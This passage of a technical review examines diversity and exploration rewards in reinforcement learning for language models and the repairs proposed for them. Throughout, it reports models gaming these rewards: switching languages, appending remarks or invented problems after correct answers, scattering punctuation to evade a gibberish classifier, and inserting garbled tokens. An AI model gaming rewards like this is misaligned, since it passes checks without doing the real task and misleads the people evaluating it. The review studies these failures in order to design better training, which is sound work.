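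The weaker bonuses are better evidence. On Countdown, coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy at a limit of 32 tokens, but neither helped at 512. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, both helped at 512 tokens, but every coefficient lowered accuracy at 4,096 tokens and above, though sometimes only slightly. At 8,192 tokens, a coefficient of 0.001 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

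The survival formula cannot fully explain these scores. At test time, Huang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability, which would have excluded a small leak. Either the distribution had become much flatter than a small leak would make it, or the damage happened during training, when they sampled from the full vocabulary.

Shen's analysis also predicts that length and vocabulary matter. It limits how far the policy's expected reward on a prompt can fall short of the best possible:

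shortfall ≤ δ²/(2λC) + λ(T log V − log N)

Here δ is the size of the gradient that remains when training stops, λ is the coefficient applied to the total entropy of the answer, and C is a positive quantity that depends on the policy. T is the answer's length, V the vocabulary size and N the number of best answers. Longer training can shrink the first term but not the second, which comes from the entropy bonus.

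With λ = 0.001, one best answer of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the second term is about 12, while a correct answer is worth only 1. For a game with ten actions and 100 steps, the term is 0.23. The bound is an upper limit on the loss, so a value of 12 means only that the theory no longer guarantees a small loss. Shen also simulated a task with 100,000 actions. An entropy bonus improved on plain training when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when only one was.

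### Keeping the bonus out of the tail

If the tail causes the damage, the obvious repair is to leave it out of the calculation. Shen's method, AEnt, ranks the tokens by probability, drops the lowest-ranked ones and rescales the rest so that their probabilities sum to 1. The bonus is the entropy of what remains:

H̃ = −Σᵥ∈A π̃(v) log π̃(v), with π̃(v) = π(v) / Σᵤ∈A π(u)

where A is the set of tokens kept. Shen dropped the bottom 33% in one experiment and 25% in another. If these are shares of the vocabulary, about 100,000 of 150,000 tokens remain after the larger cut, and the maximum entropy falls only from 11.9 to 11.5 in natural logarithms. Most of the tail is still there.

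AEnt also adjusts the coefficient λ during training, raising it when H̃ falls below a chosen range and lowering it when H̃ rises above that range, while keeping λ between fixed limits. When Shen held the coefficient constant, entropy rose sharply midway through training and the answers became longer and repeated the same reasoning, although test scores stayed similar.

TRE, short for Trust Region Entropy, cuts much deeper. Its trust region contains either the two likeliest tokens or the smallest set of tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. For a region of K tokens the bonus is

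(log V / log K) · H(π_local)

where π_local is the distribution rescaled to the region. The factor in front gives regions of all sizes the same maximum, log V. A region with one token earns nothing. In the example of the two sensible words, the model can now raise its bonus only by making those words more equal.

Including more of the tail made the results worse, as the explanation predicts. When Huang and colleagues widened the region from 99% to 99.9% of the probability, accuracy on Countdown fell from 66.96% to 65.7%. Widening it from two tokens to ten lowered accuracy from 66.28% to 65.04%. Fixing the number of tokens has its own drawback, because the bonus then favours a second token even where only one is right, such as a digit in a sum. With two tokens, the average probability of the model's top choice on Countdown dropped to about 0.67 in the middle of training, whereas it rose to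 about 0.99 without a bonus.

Jiang and colleagues also restrict the positions at which the bonus applies. Their method, SIREN, computes entropy over the likeliest tokens only, then keeps only the positions where this entropy is among the highest in the answer. These are often the words that decide where the reasoning goes next. Instead of maximising the average entropy H̄ at these positions, SIREN subtracts a penalty

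β(H̄ − H₀)²

where H₀ is the value of H̄ at the start of training. Too much entropy now costs the model as much as too little.

The table compares the three repairs with a plain entropy bonus and with no bonus. All scores are percentages of correct answers. The AEnt rows average the six mathematics benchmarks that Shen used, and the SIREN row averages five.

| Repair and model | Test | No bonus | Plain bonus | Repaired bonus |
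|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEnt, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| AEnt, DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| TRE (99%), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| TRE (99%), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| TRE (99%), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| TRE (99%), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
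| SIREN, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |

The repaired bonus beats the plain one in every row, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. Shen, like Jiang and colleagues, reported the version of each trained model that scored highest on the test problems, which makes all the figures in both papers somewhat too high. Some benchmarks are also very small. SIREN's most frequent answer was correct on 43.3% of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, against 36.7% for the best rival, a difference of two problems.

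Ablations of SIREN show that excluding the tail is not always enough. Average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 43.1% without the restriction to likely tokens, and to 44.0% without the choice of positions. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the penalty with an ordinary bonus, accuracy fell to 30.6%. They had cut the coefficient to 0.0001 to keep entropy from exploding, but it still rose far too high. This is probably because SIREN takes the set of likely tokens from the policy being trained. As the distribution flattens, more tokens are needed to make up the same share of the probability, so the set includes tail tokens again.

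### Paying for surprising answers

An entropy bonus depends on the whole distribution the model draws a token from, while a surprise bonus depends on the token drawn. The two are equal on average, but a surprise bonus can reward an unusual answer more than a predictable one in the same response group.

*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds such a bonus, B, to the outcome reward. B is the answer's average surprisal under the policy, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. The researchers had first tried counting visits to regions of an embedding space, but most answers landed in the same region or neighbouring ones.

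They expected a model to exploit this with improbable but poor answers, so they capped it. The total reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the outcome reward, α scales the surprisal, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that falls during training. With κ = 4 and ω = 1, for example, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.25, and a wrong answer worth −1 can rise no higher than −0.75. Gibberish can therefore never outscore a correct answer.

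An incoherent answer can still outscore other wrong answers. Suppose a group contains three confident wrong answers that get −1 and an incoherent one that gets −0.75. GRPO, the training algorithm in this experiment, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The incoherent answer then gets 1.73, the same as a single correct answer among three wrong ones would get without any bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the cap when every answer is wrong. The problem disappears if wrong answers get 0, because the cap is then also 0.

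Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The bonus raised accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6% when they kept its weight high early on and then cut it abruptly. A linear decrease gave 48.7%. With a constant weight, accuracy stayed at 48.2% and the entropy kept fluctuating. The cap may have prevented a collapse, but the bonus improved accuracy only when they later removed it.

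CDE also includes a different bonus for training with a critic, a network that estimates the reward an unfinished answer will eventually get. Several copies of the critic's final layer learn from different samples of the data, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their estimates. This bonus fell steadily during training, as a bonus for unfamiliarity should. With 16 copies, average accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 46.5% for ordinary training with a critic.

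### A curiosity module that pays for unlikely tokens

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bring back the prediction error of game-playing agents. Predicting the next text itself would be trivial, so their module has a harder job. It must predict how the reference model will represent the new text internally, and it is a small network that makes mistakes. At position t the bonus is

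0 if the chosen token is among the k likeliest, and otherwise ½‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖

where φ(sₜ₊₁) is an encoding of the reference model's representation of the text after the new token, and φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the module's prediction from the previous text and that token.

This condition is the opposite of a trust region, because the curiosity module rewards only tokens outside the likely set, which TRE ignores. With k = 1, the setting in the main experiments, the condition does not distinguish a good second choice from the least probable token in the vocabulary. The prediction error may well be larger for the least probable token, since the module has been trained on it less often.

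Other parts of the training limit low-probability tokens. The model samples only from its 50 most likely tokens, so it cannot receive the bonus for anything rarer, and a KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model. The results therefore don't show that the top-k condition is safe by itself.

In one experiment, Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, learned to summarise Reddit posts. The bonus raised a diversity score based on distinct n-grams from 0.21 to 0.28, and the average score from the reward model used in training rose from 0.90 to 0.95. With k = 1, about 20% of positions qualified for the bonus. When Sun and colleagues applied it at every position, diversity was about the same but the reward model's score fell to 0.88. The reward model may also fail to detect some faults. One of the five summaries that Sun and colleagues print for a post about graduate school contains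 the non-word "grearndschools", which an n-gram measure would count as new vocabulary, though a single slip proves little.

### A penalty that uniform noise avoids

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, saw that a few extremely improbable tokens could dominate an average of surprisals. Their method, CoVo, trains a model to reason without answer labels. Its main reward measures whether the intermediate steps of an answer point towards its conclusion, and a curiosity reward for each step encourages variety:

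r_cur = average surprisal of the step's tokens − ln(KL(P, U) + 1)

U is a uniform distribution and P is the step's token probability distribution. It is not entirely clear from the formula whether P covers the tokens in the step or the whole vocabulary.

Suppose it covers the tokens in the step, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. A step of four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and one in a million has an average surprisal of 3.53 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.11 if all four had probability 0.9. The penalty is only 0.25, so one bad token still multiplies the reward by about 30.

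If P covers the whole vocabulary, the penalty is larger when the model draws an improbable token from a confident distribution, but it cannot exceed about 2.6 with 150,000 tokens. Under both readings, the penalty is zero for a policy that draws every token uniformly from the vocabulary, because P then equals U. The noise therefore keeps its full surprisal of 11.9 per token. The penalty targets isolated outliers and does nothing against text that is improbable throughout.

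CoVo nevertheless scored 68.2% on a set of 500 MATH problems with a three-billion-parameter model, slightly above the 67.4% that GRPO reached with answer labels. The score reflects the whole method, including its main reward and a KL penalty, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the curiosity reward.

### Why a plain entropy bonus often changes little

An entropy bonus does not usually produce gibberish. In the comparison of repairs above, the plain bonus changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every row. Jiang and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 did not even prevent entropy collapse.

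Training for reward narrows the distribution, while the bonus widens it. If the bonus is too weak, the distribution narrows anyway and the model behaves much as it would have without a bonus. If the bonus is strong enough to outweigh this narrowing, little stops the distribution from widening further, because the bonus's push on rare tokens grows and the outcome reward disappears once every answer is wrong. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a fivefold change in the bonus coefficient separated the two outcomes. The critical value also depends on answer length and on how the bonus is averaged, so a coefficient that is safe in one system may not be in another.

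A target for entropy makes an explosion less likely, because the bonus stops once entropy reaches the target. Jin and colleagues tested such a rule with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. While entropy is below a threshold, the bonus is active and its coefficient rises by a fixed step. Otherwise, the bonus is off and the coefficient falls. They set the threshold to the model's entropy before training, about 0.37. Entropy ended at 0.31, compared with 0.02 without the bonus.

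The higher entropy brought little benefit. Training was on mathematics, where average accuracy was 45.35% with the bonus and 44.99% without it. On programming and instruction-following tasks, average accuracy was 17.98% with the bonus and 21.10% without it. Nearly all of that loss came from programming, where accuracy fell from 12.37% to 6.31%. During training, higher entropy correlated with lower accuracy in programming (rank correlation −0.89) but higher accuracy in instruction following (0.63).

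A model can also have high entropy and write meaningful text. When Jin and colleagues trained only on answers that were average or worse, entropy ended at 0.88, the highest of all their runs, yet the model solved 42.70% of the mathematics problems. Training on a bad answer lowers the probability of its tokens and raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probability, so plausible words gain the most. An entropy bonus pushes each logit by the token's probability times a factor that grows with its surprisal, which shifts the push towards less likely tokens.

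## Word-overlap rewards, language switching and gibberish filters

Entropy and surprise bonuses depend on how probable each token is, but word-overlap rewards only compare strings. A model can therefore earn them with ordinary words, as long as no other answer uses the same words in the same order. Models have done this by switching to another language, adding remarks after the answer and scattering punctuation through a sentence. Researchers have added filters that penalise incoherent text, but each filter only stops the kinds it can detect.

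### New wording for an old idea

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested a simple word-overlap reward. It compares each answer y with the other answers in its response group:

novelty(y) = different n-grams found only in y / all n-grams in y

They set n to 4. An answer scores 0 if all its 4-grams also occur in other answers, and 1 if none of them do and it never repeats itself.

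Swapping in a few synonyms is enough to get a high score. For example, "Next we multiply the length by the width to get the area" and "Next we multiply its length by the breadth to find the area" describe the same mathematical step and differ in only three of their twelve words, but they share none of their nine 4-grams. Replacing every fourth word always has this effect, because any run of four words then includes a replacement.

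*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions about images, with a diversity reward based on the first few tokens of each question. When the reward covered only the first token, the model gamed it by swapping the opening word, for example "What" for "How", and keeping the rest of the question's structure the same. Its lexical diversity score was 0.16, compared with 0.53 when the reward covered two tokens and 0.32 when it covered four.

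### Remarks after the answer

Li and colleagues tried the 4-gram reward while testing their method, DARLING, which multiplies a quality reward by a novelty score. In mathematics the quality reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earns nothing however novel it is. DARLING normally measures novelty with a learned test of meaning, which for mathematics is a classifier that judges whether two solutions use different strategies. The classifier learned from labels assigned by a larger language model and agreed with them on 89% of 200 new examples.

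The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, on 10,000 problems. They sampled eight answers to each problem, allowed up to 8,192 tokens per answer, and used no KL penalty. They then tested the model on four sets of competition problems, with 256 answers per problem. Pass@1 is the average share of answers that are correct, while pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k answers is correct:

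pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of answers sampled, c is the number that are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 256 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.8% but its pass@128 is 75%. Pass@128 therefore measures how many problems a model can solve at least occasionally, and more varied answers should raise it.

| Reward in training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
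|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × 4-gram novelty | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × learned test of meaning | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The 4-gram reward slightly lowered accuracy and raised overall pass@128 by only one point. That gain is doubtful because it came from two sets of 30 problems each, where the improvements amount to one or two problems. On OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems, pass@128 fell from 70.4% to 67.5%. If every problem is weighted equally, instead of every set, the 4-gram reward lowers overall pass@128 from 67.7% to 65.4%.

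Li and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model often earned the novelty reward by writing in a different language or commenting on the difficulty of the problem. In the example they print, the model reaches the final answer to a geometry problem, then goes on to discuss which parts were tough, what it has learned and what similar problems might look like. It writes, "Maybe even building on this to 4D someday!" and ends by rating how hard the problem was.

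Multiplying by correctness does not prevent this, because the checker only tests the final answer. Suppose a correct solution has 400 4-grams, half of which occur in no other answer, so its novelty is 0.5. If the model adds remarks containing another 400 4-grams, all new, the novelty rises to 600/800 = 0.75, and the same solution earns a 50% higher reward.

Switching languages also raises the score. A solution in Chinese shares almost nothing with seven solutions in English except the formulas, so nearly all its text counts as new. It may well be correct, but the change of language does not make its method new. The advantage shrinks when several answers in the group switch to the same language, because they then share phrases. Remarks about the problem have no such limit because the model can always phrase them differently.

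### The same reward on open-ended prompts

The 4-gram reward did much better on open-ended prompts. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 requests from real chatbot conversations, with a reward model scoring quality during training. They then tested quality on AlpacaEval and the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where another language model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. They tested diversity on NoveltyBench, which counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same prompt.

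| Reward in training | AlpacaEval wins | Arena-Hard wins (creative writing) | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Quality | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × 4-gram novelty | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × learned test of meaning | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

The 4-gram reward kept the judged quality and recovered some of the diversity that training for quality alone had removed, while the learned test recovered all of it.

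The 4-gram reward shows a larger gain in Li and colleagues' comparison than in this table because the baselines differ. Their plain run, which scored 48.7% on AlpacaEval, divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does. Their 4-gram run did not, so the table compares it with a plain run that also skips the division. Dropping the division accounts for 3.8 of the 5.1 points between the original two runs.

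The comparison of meanings also favours DARLING. NoveltyBench counts meanings with a classifier trained on human judgments of whether two answers say the same thing, and Li and colleagues trained their own classifier on judgments from the same collection. The model was therefore trained on a measure similar to the one used to test it, which may explain part of the gap between 3.59 and 5.49. But an n-gram reward is also weak here, because it can treat two answers as different when they recommend the same shop in different words.

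The 4-gram reward probably worked better here because the reward model scores the whole response, so useless remarks can lower the quality score. Consistent with this, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues saw text added after correct answers when the reward covered only the final answer, but not when a reward model scored the whole response. But Li and colleagues also changed other things between the two experiments. The open-ended runs used a different model, a small KL penalty and a limit of 1,024 tokens, which leaves much less room for digressions.

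### A penalty for gibberish

If the quality reward doesn't cover the whole text, researchers can add a separate test of coherence. Hong and colleagues did this for red teaming, in which one model learns to write test prompts for another. Besides the main reward, their model earned the two novelty rewards described earlier, based on n-gram overlap and embedding similarity. In one of their two tasks, the prompts had to resemble instructions from a real user, so the researchers also penalized unnatural text.

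The penalty relies on a public classifier that estimates the probability that a sentence is gibberish. The classifier's documentation describes three kinds: noise, such as random letters; word salad, in which real words form no sentence; and mild gibberish, which is close to a sentence but has grammatical errors. Hong and colleagues define the penalty for a text x as

G(x) = −P(x is gibberish)

It is 0 for text that the classifier considers certainly meaningful and −1 for certain gibberish. The full training objective is

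maximise the average of G(x) + R − β·KL + λ_E·(−log π(x)) + Σᵢ λᵢBᵢ(x)

R is the main reward, KL measures the distance from the reference model, −log π(x) is the surprisal, used as an entropy bonus, and the Bᵢ are the novelty rewards. The two novelty rewards and the gibberish penalty each had a weight of 1, the entropy bonus had a weight of 0.01, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.001.

Hong and colleagues found the penalty easy to satisfy. They write that every method reached G ≤ −0.1, meaning that most of the text was not gibberish. The inequality must be reversed, since text with a gibberish probability of 1 (G = −1) would also satisfy it. G ≥ −0.1 fits their explanation, because it means the classifier gives the text a gibberish probability of at most 0.1.

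This result shows only that the trained models satisfied the classifier. The examples that Hong and colleagues print from the model trained with novelty rewards include incomplete sentences, which they describe as exploiting a weakness of the model under test. If the reported level is an average, one text in ten could also be complete gibberish, as long as the others were flawless.

A penalty of this kind lowers the reward for gibberish but does not rule it out. Suppose an ordinary text loses 0.6 for n-gram overlap and 0.5 for embedding similarity, for a total of −1.1. A string of random words with no overlap and a similarity of 0.1 loses 0.1, plus 1 for the gibberish penalty, which also makes −1.1. The two texts score the same even though the classifier labels the random words as gibberish with full confidence, so only the remaining rewards can favour the ordinary text.

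### Punctuation that the classifier missed

In *GenBreak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier for a model that writes test prompts for image generators. Their novelty rewards for text also measure n-gram overlap and embedding similarity, but compare each new prompt with only the latest 1,000 so that the record doesn't fill up with common phrases. The two novelty rewards and the gibberish penalty again each had a weight of 1.

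After prolonged training, the model began to misuse punctuation to increase its diversity, and the gibberish classifier was not effective at recognising this. Extra punctuation increases a word-overlap reward because each mark splits the n-grams around it. A mark after every third word breaks every run of four words, and the model can vary both the marks and their positions without writing a new sentence.

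A trick like this can go unnoticed for a long time. If one text in 10,000 uses a kind of gibberish that the classifier misses, and each training update raises its odds by 5%, it appears in 1.3% of texts after 100 updates and 63% after 200. Meanwhile, the penalty suppresses every kind that the classifier recognises, so the classifier's score looks better and better.

Wang and colleagues added a second penalty based on fixed rules. A prompt loses 1 if it breaks any of the following rules and nothing otherwise:

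- It may contain only letters, digits, spaces and standard English punctuation.
- It may not contain two punctuation marks in a row, such as "!!" or "?;".
- It must contain at least one valid word, and the number of punctuation marks, not counting commas, may not exceed 30% of the number of words.

They report that this effectively prevented the misuse, but acknowledge that simple rules cannot capture every legitimate use of punctuation. Their ablation study tests other parts of the reward but not this one, so it is unclear how large its effect is.

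The same trick can still work under these rules. "Next we multiply; the length by: the width to; get the area" has three marks for twelve words, or 25%, and none of them are adjacent. It passes all three rules but shares no 4-gram with the same sentence without the marks. Commas are even easier to exploit because the limit does not count them. The rules prevent the most extreme cases but don't remove the incentive, although the remaining gains may be too small for the model to learn to exploit.

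### What coherence filters catch

*Fake or Real* (2025), which describes a competition in detecting manipulated texts, offers two simple tests for language switching as starting points. One calculates the percentage of English words in a text and the other the proportion of Latin characters. Both can reveal text that drifts into another language or emojis, but the paper notes that they do not help with a coherent response on the wrong topic. The character test is also unlikely to detect a switch from English to Spanish.

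The table compares three filters on several kinds of text. Wang and colleagues observed the classifier's failure on punctuation during training. The other entries are inferences from the filters' definitions, not measured results.

| Text | English-word count | Gibberish classifier | Symbol rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | Caught | Caught | Mostly missed |
| Scrambled English words | Missed | Caught | Missed |
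| Excessive punctuation | Missed | Missed | Partly caught |
| Answer in another language | Caught | Uncertain | Depends on the script |
| Remarks after the answer | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Fluent text on another subject | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Working computer code | Wrongly flagged | Uncertain | Wrongly flagged |

Coherence filters help against the random tokens that n-gram and surprisal rewards score too highly, but not against fluent nonsense, because they don't check whether a text answers its prompt. In the earlier example of the rainy afternoon, "The treaty ended a long war in Europe" would pass all three filters. The remarks that Li and colleagues found are also grammatical English, and they are even about the right problem. Relevance checks target off-topic text by comparing it with the prompt.

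These rules can also reject good text. The rule against adjacent punctuation marks would reject most computer code and almost any line of dialogue, since a comma or full stop usually stands next to a quotation mark. The rule on permitted characters would exclude many mathematical formulas and, if "letters" means the Latin alphabet, everything in Russian or Chinese. This matters little for image prompts of up to 50 tokens, but the rules would be harmful in training a general assistant.

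A classifier that looks for grammatical errors may penalise dialect, language learners' English and poetry with broken syntax. This can undermine a novelty reward, which is meant to encourage unusual but good writing. A stricter threshold would catch more gibberish but also push the model towards conventional sentences.

Gibberish can also get past a model that reads the whole text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes story-writing models whose reward came from their own checks of their stories. They learned to insert non-English tokens, and in one example the opening sentence breaks off into a string of underscores and symbols. The models had no novelty reward that could explain this, and their stories contained more repeated n-grams after training than before (13.6 compared with 11.5 on the paper's scale). Their checks evidently didn't penalize such fragments enough to prevent them.

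### Adding penalties as new tricks appear

Training a model against a filter makes the filter's score a poor measure of quality, so detecting failures requires a separate test. *SAGA* (2026) uses one when training models for Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. The reward depends on whether a grammar parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, accepts the generated sentences. A second parser, Stanza, also analyses the model's text but never contributes to the reward.

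The researchers subtract Stanza's quality score from the share of sentences that the reward parser accepts. If the gap exceeds 0.20, they conclude that the model is exploiting the reward parser instead of improving its grammar. They had to change the criterion for Icelandic, where the gap was large for every model because the text differed from the parsers' training data. There, they flag a model if its score from the reward parser rises while its Stanza score falls below its level before training. Comparing the two parsers can reveal faulty text that only one accepts, but not grammatical nonsense that both accept.

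Finding a trick still leaves the problem of stopping it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate the work that Wang and colleagues did by hand. Their method, Dynalize, has a language model read 32 training samples every five steps and look for bad habits that the reward seems to favour. It can add one new penalty each time, written as a short description. A second model then checks every training sample against the current list, and the reward becomes

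reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

The method drops a penalty once none of the samples trigger it any more.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on story writing with a reward model and no novelty reward. By step 15 the list included penalties for two kinds of incoherence. One was for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself or goes in circles, which a gibberish classifier would probably accept. The other was for garbled fragments, including random non-English characters and malformed words. Later penalties covered other habits, such as continuing a story long after its natural ending.

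The added penalties improved the stories. Near the end of training, the model trained with them scored 60.8 on a creative writing benchmark, compared with 56.0 for a model trained on the reward model alone. The reward model gave the better stories a lower average score, 10.9 instead of 12.2, which suggests that part of the higher score had come from the tricks.

In a second task, which was to reply to counselling patients, Baldo and colleagues tried instead to fix the reward model by retraining it with about 15,000 extra comparisons that ranked good replies above replies showing the habits they had found. The new reward model was just as easy to exploit, and most of the penalties Dynalize then wrote differed from the earlier ones.

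Dynalize can respond faster than a researcher who has to notice each trick and write a rule for it, but it cannot act until the trick appears in the samples. With a novelty reward, a model penalized for one kind of meaningless variation could switch to another kind that is not yet penalized and still earn the full reward.

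## Embedding rewards, off-topic text and relevance checks

A reward for distance between embeddings gives a model little for rewording, because a good encoder gives the original and reworded text almost the same vector. Scattering punctuation through the text earns little for the same reason, as does switching to another language if the encoder covers both languages. When the reward is based on word overlap instead, a few synonyms can be enough to earn it in full.

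To get a larger reward, the model has to change what the text means. A school mathematics problem has only a few correct methods of solution, all involving the same quantities, while there are many more unrelated subjects to write about. The usual distance formulas do not include the prompt, so the largest rewards go to answers that are partly or wholly off topic.

### Distance without a quality reward

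Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, trained a model on embedding distance alone. They were studying long conversations between three copies of a language model, which tend to stay close to where they started. To counteract this, they trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters while it talked. At each turn it sampled six continuations, and each one received

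r = 0.7 log(1 − s_recent + ε) + 0.3 log(1 − s_early + ε)

Here s_recent is the similarity to the last two rounds and to what the other copies had just written, s_early is the similarity to the first three rounds, and ε is a small constant. The reward did not measure quality or relevance, although there was a KL penalty.

In all three runs of 200 rounds, the text broke down into code fragments, stray words from several languages and short repeated phrases. One run kept producing variants of "next step" in English and Chinese. The average distance between runs still rose by 0.26 compared with untrained models, because each run settled on different nonsense. Within a run, the text moved away from its starting point early, with no clear evidence that it moved further. The vocabulary also soon stopped growing, so counting different words would have shown the problem even though the distance between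 runs did not.

Three runs, a small sample, indicate that the nonsense a trained policy writes can lie far enough from other text to score well on an embedding measure. Measurements of random strings had left this question open.

### The DQO objective

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues combine distance with quality. Their method, DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), samples k answers to a prompt and maximises the expected value of

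Σᵢ r(x, yᵢ) + α log det L − β KL

where r is the quality reward, L is the matrix of cosine similarities between the answers, and α sets the weight of diversity.

In practice the researchers use L + I instead of L. The identity matrix I supplies the extra 1 in each diagonal entry that, as described earlier, keeps the logarithm finite when answers are duplicates. The researchers also give each answer its own share of the diversity reward, equal to the amount by which the logarithm would fall without that answer:

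shareᵢ = log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

L₋ᵢ is the matrix for the other k − 1 answers. In a group of four, an answer unrelated to the other three gets log 2 = 0.69, and a fourth copy of the same answer gets log 1.25 = 0.22. The identity matrix thus limits what an answer can gain by being different. The researchers divide the quality scores by an empirical maximum, so the best answers score about 1.

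These are the full counts from the city experiment described earlier:

| Reward in training | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

With average pairwise distance, two cities made up 85% of the recommendations. The determinant produced eleven cities instead of four, but those counts overstate its advantage. Two recommendations drawn at random from the same row name the same city 94% of the time with quality only, 38% with average distance and 29% with the determinant.

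### Weakening the identity term

The identity matrix can also have a weight γ, which makes the determinant det(L + γI). Chen and colleagues varied γ while training a one-billion-parameter model on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 written instructions. The table gives their results for α = 1. The second column, calculated from the formula, is the difference in diversity reward between an unrelated answer and a fourth copy. Distinct-1 is the share of different words among ten answers, and quality is the reward model's score.

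| γ | Reward for being unrelated | Distinct-1 | Quality, one answer | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.57 | 3.44 | 6.38 |

At γ = 0.1 the vocabulary was twice as varied, but quality fell by nearly half, from 6.56 with the identity term at full weight to 3.44. Even the best of ten answers at γ = 0.1 scored below a single answer from the full-weight model. The paper elsewhere gives 5.92 for the full-weight setting, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but 3.44 is far below both figures. Halving α at γ = 0.1 raised quality to 6.04.

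The second column suggests an explanation. Quality adds about 1 at most, so an answer that gains 2.12 by being unrelated to the others can lose all its quality and still score higher. But the size of this gap cannot be the full explanation. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, raising α to 5 with the full identity term widens the gap to 2.35, yet accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 76.3% at α = 1. With γ = 0.1 and α = 1, accuracy was 73.3%.

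A small γ can reward slight departures from a duplicate more than a large α does. If the similarity between each pair of four answers falls from 0.95 to 0.90, each answer gains 0.28 with γ = 0.1 and α = 1, but only 0.21 with γ = 1 and α = 5. Solutions to school problems are very similar, so a lot of the training probably takes place in this range.

### A second problem after the answer

The GSM8K results above come from training with a reward model. When Chen and colleagues used an outcome reward instead, the model learned to answer the question correctly and then add irrelevant text.

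In the paper's example, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than the number of silver coins, and the question is how many coins there are in total. The model works out that there are 40 silver coins, adds the 70 gold coins and writes 110 after four hash signs, as the answer format requires. It then poses a multiple-choice question about the units digit of 5¹ + 5² + … + 5²⁰⁰⁵ and begins to solve it. The new question doesn't change the outcome reward, but it moves the embedding of the whole response away from those of the other solutions.

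The researchers tried to prevent this with a relevance check. They multiplied the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response:

diversity reward = α · cos(φ(x), φ(yᵢ)) · diversity

where φ is the encoder. Irrelevant text should lower the similarity and forfeit some of the diversity reward.

The model then added text that was superficially related to the prompt. In the printed problem, Bobby takes a 30-minute lunch and two 15-minute breaks each day at the office. The model correctly calculates that these add up to 5 hours in five days. It then writes a new problem about Bobby's dog, which is on a diet and needs a two-minute walk for every meal, and concludes that seven meals require 14 minutes of walking. One condition in the new problem makes little sense, and the solution ignores it.

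The response contains two marked answers, 5 and then 14. If it counted as correct, the checker must have accepted 5. A checker that used the last marked answer would have rejected it, but the model could then have left 14 unmarked.

### Why the similarity check failed

Prompt similarity measures what a text is about. Bobby, meals and minutes all occur in the original question, so a problem about Bobby's dog is close to it in subject, even though the new problem doesn't help answer the question. The check also gives one score to the whole response, and the genuine solution at the beginning raises that score.

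Multiplying the diversity reward by similarity to the prompt is also a weak deterrent to off-topic text. Suppose four responses contain the same solution, and each adds an equal amount of text on a different, unrelated subject. If the encoder roughly averages the two halves, the similarity between any two responses falls from 1 to 0.5, and each response's share of the diversity reward rises from 0.22 to 0.56. Its similarity to the prompt falls only to 1/√2, or 71%, of what it was, so the product of its reward share and prompt similarity is 77% higher than before.

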